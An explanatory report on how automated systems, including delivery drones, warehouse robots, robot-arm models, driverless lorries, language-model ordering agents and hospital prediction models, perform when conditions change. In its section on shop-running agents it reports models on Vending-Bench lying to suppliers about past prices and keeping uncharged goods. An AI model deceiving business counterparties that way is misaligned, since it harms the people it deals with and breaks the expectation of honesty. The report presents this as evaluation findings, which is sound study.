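The drones hit the crane in good conditions for their sensors, with daylight, calm air and ten miles of visibility. Yet Amazon said its internal review found no issue with the drones or their technology, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. That finding is hard to reconcile with FLYING's description of the MK30, which is supposed to respond to an unexpected obstacle by switching to vertical flight, scanning for a clear spot and making a "safe contingent landing". Either the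 drones failed to detect the boom in time, or Amazon was relying on the rooftop scans to keep routes clear. Amazon responded by adding inspections for obstructions such as cranes, which makes the map more current but doesn't help a drone when the map is wrong.

The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's flight data stopped. A rule that closes a route whenever an aircraft on it stops sending data, for any reason, would have kept the second drone on the ground. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a US pilots' group, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

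### Cables above back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, had dropped its package and was climbing away when it clipped an overhead internet cable. It made a safe contingency landing. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fibre-optic cable at the same stage of a delivery. The customer said the impact knocked off a propeller (Gil, 2026, *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*). The drone came down on a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt in either accident.

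Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* quotes an interview in which the customer recalled realising that the drone was under a wire and would rise into it. A drone that hovers at 13 feet has presumably already descended past such a cable. To climb safely, it must either have detected and recorded the cable on the way down or be able to detect obstacles above it. The FAA has not yet published a cause.

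In February 2026, another MK30 flew into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight at the time, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026). Service had begun in Richardson only weeks earlier, and in Waco in the same month as the accident there. Amazon planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026, so much of its flying is in new places anyway, and these two accidents don't show that new places are more dangerous.

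Amazon says it makes nearly 6,000 drone flights a day and delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. If the total was between 200,000 and 900,000, the two crashes in Richardson and Huntington Woods amount to one per 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries. The true rate could be higher, because these are only the crashes that became public. The NTSB classed the Waco accident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it.

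The safe contingent landing can go wrong when a drone faces two hazards at once. In a February 2025 test at Pendleton, described in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended. According to the full analysis, reposted by Adam Report (2025), it hit the cart, came to rest beside it, made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and fell. A programme that tested each hazard alone could have passed the MK30 on both, because the sensible response to traffic above is to descend, which conflicts with staying clear of a cart below.

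### Robots that share a floor

A fallback that works for one machine can also fail when two use it at the same time. In September 2024, Amazon was testing how its MK30 drone copes with a dead motor. After a planned motor failure, one drone headed for an alternate landing pad. Operators then mistakenly launched a second drone, which also had a planned motor failure and headed for the same pad. The two collided about 130 feet above it, Drone News Africa reports.

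Warehouse robots constantly have to avoid this kind of conflict. At Ocado, a British online supermarket, hundreds of wheeled robots run along a grid on top of stacked storage boxes and lift out the ones they need. A common way to keep such robots apart is to reserve space in advance. A central program gives each robot a list of grid cells and times, such as cell 40 at second 10 and cell 41 at second 11. It rejects any plan that would put two robots in one cell at once or make two neighbours swap places.

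These plans are safe only while every robot is where the program's record places it. If a wheel slips and a robot stops in cell 40 while the record places it in cell 41, the program may send another robot through cell 40, and that second robot's plan will contain no error. If the stopped robot reports its position correctly, the program can close the cell, but the delay still spreads. On a lane that carries 30 robots a minute, a four-minute closure makes 120 robots wait or detour, and the detours crowd nearby lanes.

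On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). The London Fire Brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters, and around 800 staff left the building, The Grocer reported. Nobody was hurt, but Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders or divert them to other sites.

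The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the warehouse was working again on 18 July. Ocado credited fire measures that it had largely introduced after a safety review in 2019. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that an electrical fault led to the total loss of Ocado's Andover warehouse that year. The trigger at Andover was therefore a component failure. There seems to be no public report on why three robots came to be in the same place at Erith, so the trigger there may have been a component failure, a behavioural failure or both.

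That gap is typical. Employers in Britain and the United States must report serious injuries at work, but they generally have no duty to publish an account of a robot collision that hurts nobody. The Erith incident became public because people could see the smoke and customers had their grocery orders cancelled. Few people outside the companies that run these fleets know how often robots jam or collide on an ordinary day, or whether unfamiliar conditions are the cause.

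### Robot arms when something has moved

There is far more evidence on robot arms, though it comes from simulated tests, not warehouses. Many recent arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Recent models succeed well over 90% of the time, and *RageVLA* (2026) describes the benchmark as saturated.

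Two test sets from October 2025 change the conditions in LIBERO's tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has 10,030 variants covering seven types of change, including 1,599 with a different camera view and 1,525 with a different object layout, according to *DIVA* (2026). In its standard test, the model trains only on the original LIBERO demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. It gives a model 200 attempts for each type of change in each of four groups of tasks, according to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026).

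The table gives success rates, in per cent, for four models. The figures for w²VLA come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), those for ΔWAM from *ΔWAM* (2026), and those for π0 and PatchWAM from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026).

| Change | w²VLA (LIBERO-Plus) | ΔWAM (LIBERO-Plus) | π0 (LIBERO-PRO) | PatchWAM (LIBERO-PRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
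| None | 88.6 | 98.2 | 92.3 | 98.4 |
| Instruction reworded | 88.6 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 96.8 |
| Lighting | 87.0 | 86.8 | – | – |
| Objects look different | – | – | 90.5 | 80.8 |
| Camera view | 9.8 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Object layout | 67.3 | 58.4 | – | – |
| Objects start elsewhere | – | – | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Different task | – | – | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The models mostly succeed when the right movement stays the same. An arm that learned to reach for a white bowl can use the same movement for a blue one, but it will miss if the bowl is somewhere else. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) attributes the good scores on changed appearance to the fact that these changes need no new trajectory. If the camera moves instead, the bowl appears at a different place in the image even though it hasn't moved, so a learned link from image to movement sends the arm in the wrong direction.

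A model that ignores the instruction can still score highly when it is reworded, as long as the scene is enough to indicate the task, so high scores on reworded instructions don't show understanding. The different-task test checks whether a model follows the instruction or only the scene, and π0 and PatchWAM almost always fail it. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* found the same pattern when models were asked for a different object in a familiar scene, and concluded that the models rely heavily on visual cues. This is another case of shortcut learning, with the scene serving as the shortcut, as the hospital's metal marker did.

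The scores for object layout are much higher than those for objects that start in different positions, although the two changes sound alike. Part of the reason is probably that LIBERO-Plus counts added clutter as a layout change, along with moved targets, and a robot arm can ignore clutter. Averaging over several conditions can hide even larger differences. π0 averages 54.7% over the five LIBERO-PRO conditions in the table, but it succeeds about nine times in ten under three of them and never under the other two.

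Newer designs do better on particular changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to what the arm observes instead of in fixed room coordinates, and reaches 69.7% under changed camera views. *RageVLA* takes accurate object positions as input, so it does not have to rely on a memorised path. Its performance falls much more slowly as objects move further away, but it depends on another source to supply the right positions.

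A commercial picking arm may have been trained on far more varied scenes than those in LIBERO's demonstrations, so these scores don't measure how often warehouse robots fail. They do show that a model can score above 90% and still fail completely after someone moves a bowl.

### Driverless lorries

Lorry operators can postpone a load until the next day, an option taxi companies mostly lack. When the US company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, it limited them to daytime and good weather, then added night driving that summer. A fixed route also lets an operator study the road and look up planned roadworks beforehand. These limits mean a lorry encounters unfamiliar conditions less often, but it still needs a good fallback. A storm can form during the roughly four-hour trip, and Waymo's cars drove into a Phoenix construction zone even though it was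 on the authorities' schedule.

In the best-documented failure, in April 2022, a self-driving lorry run by TuSimple, then a leading developer, suddenly veered left on a motorway near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. There were people on board, but nobody was hurt. According to an internal company report that later became public, the safety driver had tried to switch the automated system back on before it had restarted properly, and the lorry carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, a lorry covers more than four kilometres in that time. TuSimple blamed human error, but software that checked the age of each command could have discarded this one. The unfamiliar condition was a sequence of events inside the lorry that its designers had not allowed for.

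Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, including lorries, on public roads. It does not cover near misses, or cases where a lorry enters a closed lane without hitting anything. It also does not cover private roads, such as those in the Texas oilfields where another developer, Kodiak, began its driverless work. Operators do not have to report how far their lorries drive in rain, in fog or through roadworks, so even a complete list of crashes would not give a crash rate for any of those conditions.

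## What do automated ordering systems do when demand or supply changes?

Most of the evidence on how automated ordering systems cope with change comes from simulated supply chains and shops, with only a little from real firms. This is because safety regulators don't investigate when ordering software buys far too much or too little, whereas lorry crashes usually have to be reported.

### How software turns a forecast into an order

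Many ordering systems use an order-up-to rule, in which the software sets a target and orders enough to bring the shop's stock up to it. Stock here means goods on the shelf plus goods already on their way, minus any owed to customers. The target is the forecast daily demand multiplied by the number of days an order has to cover (*L*, which depends mainly on the delivery delay), plus some safety stock.

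Suppose a shop sells 100 cartons of milk a day. Its ordering software forecasts demand by averaging the last 8 days of sales, and sets a stock target of 4 days' forecast demand plus 60 cartons of safety stock. The target is normally 460, and the software orders 100 cartons a day to replace those sold. On one hot day, customers buy 140. The average rises to 105 and the target to 480, so the software orders 160 cartons, 140 to replace the day's sales and 20 to reach the new target. Eight days later, the hot day drops out of the average and the target falls back to 460, so the software orders only 80, although customers are buying 100 as usual.

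The wholesaler sees only that the store's order jumped by 60 cartons. If it uses the same rule, it orders 90 more than usual from the distributor. The distributor then orders 135 more from the factory, which raises production by about 200. This growth, from 40 extra cartons at the till to about 200 at the factory, is called the bullwhip effect.

Its usual measure is the variance of a stage's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. With a forecast that averages the last *p* days, any departure from normal demand changes the order by 1 + *L*/*p* times as much on the day itself, and by *L*/*p* times as much in the opposite direction *p* days later. If demand on different days is independent, the two effects add up to:

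Var(orders) / Var(demand) = (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With *L* = 4 and *p* = 8, the formula gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi, 2000) presents the formula as a lower bound, because software that also recalculates its safety stock from recent sales will produce larger swings.

If four stages in a row each forecast from the orders they receive, the variance of orders at the top is at least 2.5⁴, or about 39, times the variance of customer demand. If all four forecast from the shop's own sales figures instead, the delays add up to *L* = 16 and the formula gives a ratio of 13. Sharing sales data therefore removes much of the added variance, but a good deal remains because of the delays.

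Averaging over more days makes orders vary less. At *p* = 40 the ratio for one stage is only 1.22, but the software takes 40 days to catch up with a lasting change in demand, such as the closure of the rival shop across the road. No value of *p* suits both a lasting change and a temporary one, such as a hot day, and the two look the same in the first day's sales figures.

If deliveries slow down so that *L* doubles to 8 days, and someone updates *L* in the software, the ratio for one stage rises from 2.5 to 5. If nobody updates it, the swings stay the same, but the target of 460 cartons has to cover 8 days, during which customers will want 800.

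### Ordering in the 2020 pandemic

The largest test of these systems in real firms came in spring 2020, when offices and restaurants closed because of Covid-19 and households stockpiled food and toilet paper. Forecasting models had learned how sales depended on season, price and day of the week, and within days those patterns no longer held. In May 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that an automated inventory system at a company supplying sauces to Indian retailers failed when it received bulk orders unlike any in its training data.

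Empty shelves made the forecasts worse because sales records leave out what customers wanted to buy after a product ran out. Software that treats sales as demand will underestimate demand when it is highest.

Demand for the things people bought in lockdown later fell, and at the end of April 2022 the US retailer Target held 43% more inventory by value than a year earlier. People made many of the ordering decisions in both years, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the software caused.

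Not every firm amplifies demand as the formula predicts. In *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (2007), Cachon, Randall and Schmidt found the effect in US industry data for wholesaling but generally not for retail. Firms with strongly seasonal sales tended to smooth their orders, for instance by buying ahead of an expected peak. They can do this before Christmas, but not before a surge they don't foresee, such as one caused by a pandemic.

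### Language models in the Beer Game

The standard experiment on the bullwhip effect is the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom exercise used in management schools for decades. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each decides once a week how many cases of beer to order. They cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Shipments take two weeks to arrive. Customers want 4 cases a week for four weeks and then 8 a week for the rest of the game. Human teams regularly handle this modest change very badly.

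Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. Each agent was a separate copy of the same model, and its prompt listed its stock, its backlog, the order it had just received, its own last order and its last delivery. In some versions of the game, a central program also gave every agent the current customer demand, or a budget limited what each agent could spend. The table shows average total costs in dollars over 20 weeks.

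| Model | No help | Demand shared | Spending capped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

(The paper's main text calls the last model Qwen-3 4B, but its appendix has Qwen2.5 3B. Either is small enough to run on a laptop.)

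The human benchmark is the average cost of student teams at Georgia Tech, $3,207. The best result in the table, Qwen's $652, is 80% lower, which is the paper's headline figure. But a few teams with very high costs raise the student average, even after Long and colleagues excluded one that ran up $208,920. The median team's cost was $1,735, and seven of the eleven teams did better than GPT-5 mini's unaided average. Qwen's lead over the students is more solid, since only one team did better than unaided Qwen and none beat $652.

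The newer models may do better than older ones partly because they use the familiar order-up-to rule. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier article on the same project, reported that the newer models often worked out this rule for themselves, while older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders.

Giving GPT-4o mini a five-week demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut the model's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's demand alone.

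### The same game, with different results

An average over 30 games is a poor guide to the result a firm would get from one. In a 25-week version of the game, Long and colleagues kept the demand, prompt and rules identical and still found large differences between runs. GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst game cost $8,644. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 45% for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen.

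The retailer's orders barely differed from run to run. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. These differences grew as the weeks passed. They remained large even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand cannot have caused them. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the retailer might order 6 cases in one run and 9 in another, which puts the other three agents in different situations from then on.

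Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip, and they separate it from the ordinary kind by splitting the variance of an order *q* into two parts, where *D* is the path of customer demand:

Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* given *D*]) + E[Var(*q* given *D*)]

The first part comes from demand and the second from the agents' own inconsistency. To show how the second part grows, the paper analyses a simplified chain in which each stage uses the order-up-to rule and exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent weeks more weight. Each stage multiplies the variance of independent incoming orders by:

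Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks that the target covers and λ is the weight on the latest week. If every agent also adds a random error with variance σ² to its target, these errors alone make the variance of stage *k*'s orders at least 2σ²(1 + Γ + … + Γ^(*k*−1)). The factor of 2 arises because an agent that orders five cases too many this week will order five too few next week to make up for it.

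With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's orders then have a variance of 2σ², and the factory's at least 56σ². Real language models do not follow this rule exactly, and the simplified chain allows negative orders, but the calculation shows why small inconsistencies in the retailer's orders can become large ones in the factory's.

A common remedy for an inconsistent model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, but the runs still differed widely. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

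Voting works when a model gives the same answer most of the time and only occasionally gives a different one. If its answers are split almost evenly between 8, 12 and 20 cases, even a vote of 100 can produce a different result each time. Voting also doesn't correct errors that appear in most of the answers, such as the untrained models' tendency to order too much when there was a backlog and to leave beer already on its way out of the calculation.

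### What training changed

Training the model on the task worked much better. Long and colleagues had Qwen play batches of simulated games, then adjusted it to be more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs than in the other games of the batch, and less likely to repeat the rest. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. They trained one shared model on all four roles, and it then played each role separately, with access only to that role's information.

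Over 30 games of 25 weeks each, the average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, the cost of the worst game from $2,847 to $1,353, and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%. When each role had its own model, trained on that role's costs, the results were worse than with no training.

The paper concludes that good training needs cost information from the whole chain. Its results support this less clearly than it suggests, because the best version of the shared model learned from each agent's own later costs, not from the chain's total. Training one model on the experience of all four roles may have mattered more. In a real supply chain, this would still require companies to share data.

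A spending cap gave much of the benefit without any training. It cut the untrained model's average cost by 22%, the cost of its worst game by 45% and its coefficient of variation to 12%. But the experimenters set the cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A firm that expects to sell 1,000 cases and caps its orders at 2,000 will run short if customers want 3,000. The cap could therefore fail when demand rises unexpectedly, which is when a safeguard matters most.

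These games also test a learned policy on unfamiliar demand. In training, demand varied randomly around a level that stayed the same throughout a game, usually between 5 and 20 cases. In the test, demand jumped suddenly from 4 to 8 cases. The test was mild, because training had included these quantities and no supplier failed or slowed down.

Ordering systems that learn can still produce the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than demand. In the Beer Game experiments in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), two standard reinforcement-learning methods significantly amplified swings in demand, while a simple moving-average rule did not.

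A field experiment at the Chinese retailer JD.com provides some evidence that models that learn how much to order can work in practice. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (2023), Qi, Shi and colleagues tested a model that learned order quantities directly from past data. It had lower holding and stock-out costs than the company's existing method. They did not design the experiment to test a sudden shock.

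### When one agent improves, or all of them cooperate

A company might upgrade its own ordering agent while its suppliers and customers keep their old ones. *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents) suggests that this can backfire. The researchers filled the four roles with weaker models (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1), then replaced one or all of them with stronger ones (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5), and ran each arrangement 32 times. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases, with no lasting change.

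Using a stronger agent as the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered that company's costs but raised the total across the supply chain. The agents gave too little weight to orders still in transit. An agent still waiting for 50 cases it ordered may order 50 more, and a stronger agent that makes the same mistake can react even more sharply to misleading orders from the companies it supplies. Upgrading only the retailer's agent, which receives actual customer orders, helped somewhat. Costs were lowest when all four agents were strong and had access to each other's stock levels.

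Jiang and colleagues found that sharing stock figures made orders steadier in every team made up entirely of weak models or entirely of strong ones. With GPT-5 in all four roles, the average variance of orders fell from 31 to 14. Long and colleagues found that sharing these figures helped their agents little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The two groups used different models and demand patterns, so a firm would have to test whether sharing stock figures helps in its own system.

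The comparison with human players again depends on a few extreme teams. Without shared information, the median variance of orders was 20 and 31 in two groups of human players, against 12 to 23 for the language models. The human means were 8,434 and 1,148 because some teams completely lost control of their orders. The models' orders were about as erratic as a typical human team's, but the models lost control far less often.

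*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) describes a 150-day simulation of a supply chain with a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer. From day 60, the chain faced one of four disruptions: slower production, late deliveries, a 50% rise in demand, or the loss of 70% of the manufacturer's stock. Agents designed to cooperate often met less than 5% of customer demand, compared with about 11% for a fixed ordering rule.

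A flaw in the program around the agents caused the failure. The manufacturer ordered for the whole chain, as intended, but the code had no step for sending the goods on. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer, which no longer placed orders, ran out. This behavioural failure is not evidence that language models cooperate badly.

The fixed rule is also a poor baseline. There were no disruptions in the first 60 of the 150 days, so a chain that met demand until then would have scored nearly 40% even if it sold nothing afterwards. The chain using the fixed rule scored 11%, so it must have been failing before the disruptions began. After Dhar added the missing step and raised the stock targets, the chain met all demand during a transport disruption. That test used ordinary code for part of the language model's work.

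### Agents that run a shop

An AI agent running a shop has to find suppliers, agree prices and notice when a delivery has not come, as well as choose quantities. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on these tasks with a simulated vending machine. The better models of the time usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. The failures did not cluster around the point where a model's memory filled up.

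Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes supply less dependable. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. Sales depend on price, weather and season. Deliveries can be late, some suppliers try to cheat, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier that turned out to have closed, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

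Newer models do far better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The models can therefore get through a year with unreliable suppliers, but the benchmark doesn't compare years with and without closures or late deliveries, so these figures don't show how much such disruptions cost.

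A test that scores only money would also count dishonest conduct as good purchasing. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old prices were about 21% lower than what it had actually paid. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it had not been charged for.

AI models running real shops have faced problems that the simulation mostly lacks, especially customers who mislead the shopkeeper for fun. In Project Vend, Anthropic let its Claude models run a small shop in its own office. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* describes how employees persuaded the first version to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. Later versions did better, largely because Anthropic gave them better tools and made them follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. Adding an AI manager was less successful, as it cut discounts by 80% but tripled refunds.

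In December 2025, Claude ran a kiosk in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, starting with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, Futurism reports. The kiosk used an older model than those Andon Labs tested in September 2026, so its losses don't show how today's models would do with the same customers.

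## How do diagnostic and warning models behave in new hospitals?

There is much more public evidence about medical models than about ordering software, because hospitals record what happens to each patient and researchers publish comparisons of the models' predictions with those outcomes. Most of these models advise a clinician rather than diagnose or treat alone. For example, they mark suspicious scans or score a patient's risk of getting worse. Researchers usually measure them by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

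### What changes between hospitals

University hospitals take sicker patients than community hospitals, and more of those patients have several diseases at once. Hospitals also use different equipment. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUROC when researchers tested them on scans from another.

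Staff habits, like equipment, can affect how well a model works in a new hospital. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of patient-record software to US hospitals, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was trained on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, a definition that a critic of the model calls imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model partly learned when doctors at the original hospitals became suspicious. In a hospital where doctors order antibiotics later, this information reaches the model later.

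Clinicians also respond to the model's alarms. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, a patient counts as septic only if staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm can prompt staff to do both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as septic and the alarm more likely to appear correct.

The conditions a model works in can also change within a single hospital. Sepsis alerts jumped when Covid-19 arrived, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), also lists new treatment guidelines and replacement laboratory equipment as causes of failed predictions.

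### The same alarm at 10% and at 1%

As in the earlier example of a chest X-ray model moved to a screening clinic, alarms become less reliable where a disease is rarer, even if the model detects it equally well. Let *s* be the model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags), *c* its specificity (the share of healthy patients it leaves alone) and π the prevalence of the disease. Then:

Share of alarms that are true = *s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π))

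If a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, about 49% of its alarms are true when 10% of patients have the condition, but only about 8% are true when 1% of patients have it.

Epic's sepsis model for children is an extreme case. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a test on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York sites, of which 189 involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of the sepsis cases, and 3% of its alarms were true. Those figures imply roughly 2,200 false alarms, or more than 30 for each true one, although the false alarms affected about 1.3% of the visits without sepsis (a specificity near 99%).

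Only one visit in about 880 involved sepsis, so a tool that never raised an alarm would have been right for about 99.9% of visits. The article cites as a strength that 99% of children without an alarm did not have sepsis, but with sepsis this rare, that figure is weak evidence that the model can detect it.

### Radiology models on outside images

The broadest evidence on how models perform in new hospitals comes from imaging. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested 86 algorithms both on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. Performance fell on the outside data for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of them, and by at least 0.10 for 21. The studies' design did not predict which algorithms' performance would fall most.

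The 81% is less striking than it sounds, because chance alone would make about half of the algorithms do slightly worse even if moving made no difference. The quarter that lost 0.10 or more are more concerning. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average fall of 6% across 77 studies, but results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop, so a hospital that buys a model can't assume it will get the average.

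Recent results are often better. In the six studies from 2022 to 2025 in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, most drops in score were small, such as from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that distinguishes Covid-19 from influenza on chest scans. One model for finding multiple sclerosis lesions scored 0.836 on outside scans after ordinary training and 0.933 after its developers added synthetic images to the training data. Six studies are too few to show that the problem is disappearing.

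### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a case of shortcut learning. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH.

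A network trained on both collections reached an AUROC of 0.931 on X-rays from the same two sources that were held out of training. It reached 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, where 1.0% showed pneumonia. The Indiana figure is uncertain because it rests on only about 40 pneumonia cases, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the same study, a network could identify which hospital a film came from more than 99.9% of the time. The hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia in this dataset, which had about 42,000 films from Mount Sinai and 112,000 from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image of the lungs and calls every Mount Sinai film pneumonia and every NIH film clear would catch about 92% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flag about 20% of the other films. Its AUROC would be the average of 0.92 and 0.80, or 0.86.

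In Indiana every film came from the same place, so a film's source could not help the model tell patients apart. As with the metal marker, testing on pooled held-back films from the original hospitals could not have exposed the shortcut. Scoring the model separately within each hospital would have removed the advantage, because every patient's film would then have the same source. Developers who pool data from many hospitals to make a model more general should run that check, because pooling created the shortcut here.

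### What became of Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. It flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. It flagged only 183 septic patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

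*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis is harder to tell apart from other medical problems in such patients.

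Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic explained in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the new version uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which did not exist when the company built the first. Hospitals can train the new version on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

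*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version of the model locally. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and performed worse at every site, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The table gives the new version's results, with each site's alarm set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases that the model scored.

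| Health system | Prevalence of sepsis | AUROC | Alarm threshold (0–100) | Alarms that were true | Sepsis cases without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A threshold copied from one hospital could be badly wrong for another. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would detect far fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

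The last column matters because the model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers excluded patients who became septic before then, who made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the other 70%, so the model caught about 42% of all Michigan's septic patients in time. How quickly a hospital's laboratory returns a blood count affects the model's usefulness as much as some software changes would.

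Michigan had more than twice as much sepsis as MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms were true because the model's specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Part of the difference in specificity probably comes from which patients were counted. Half of MetroHealth's visits lasted under about five hours, and patients with minor problems, such as a sprained wrist, are easy to score as low-risk.

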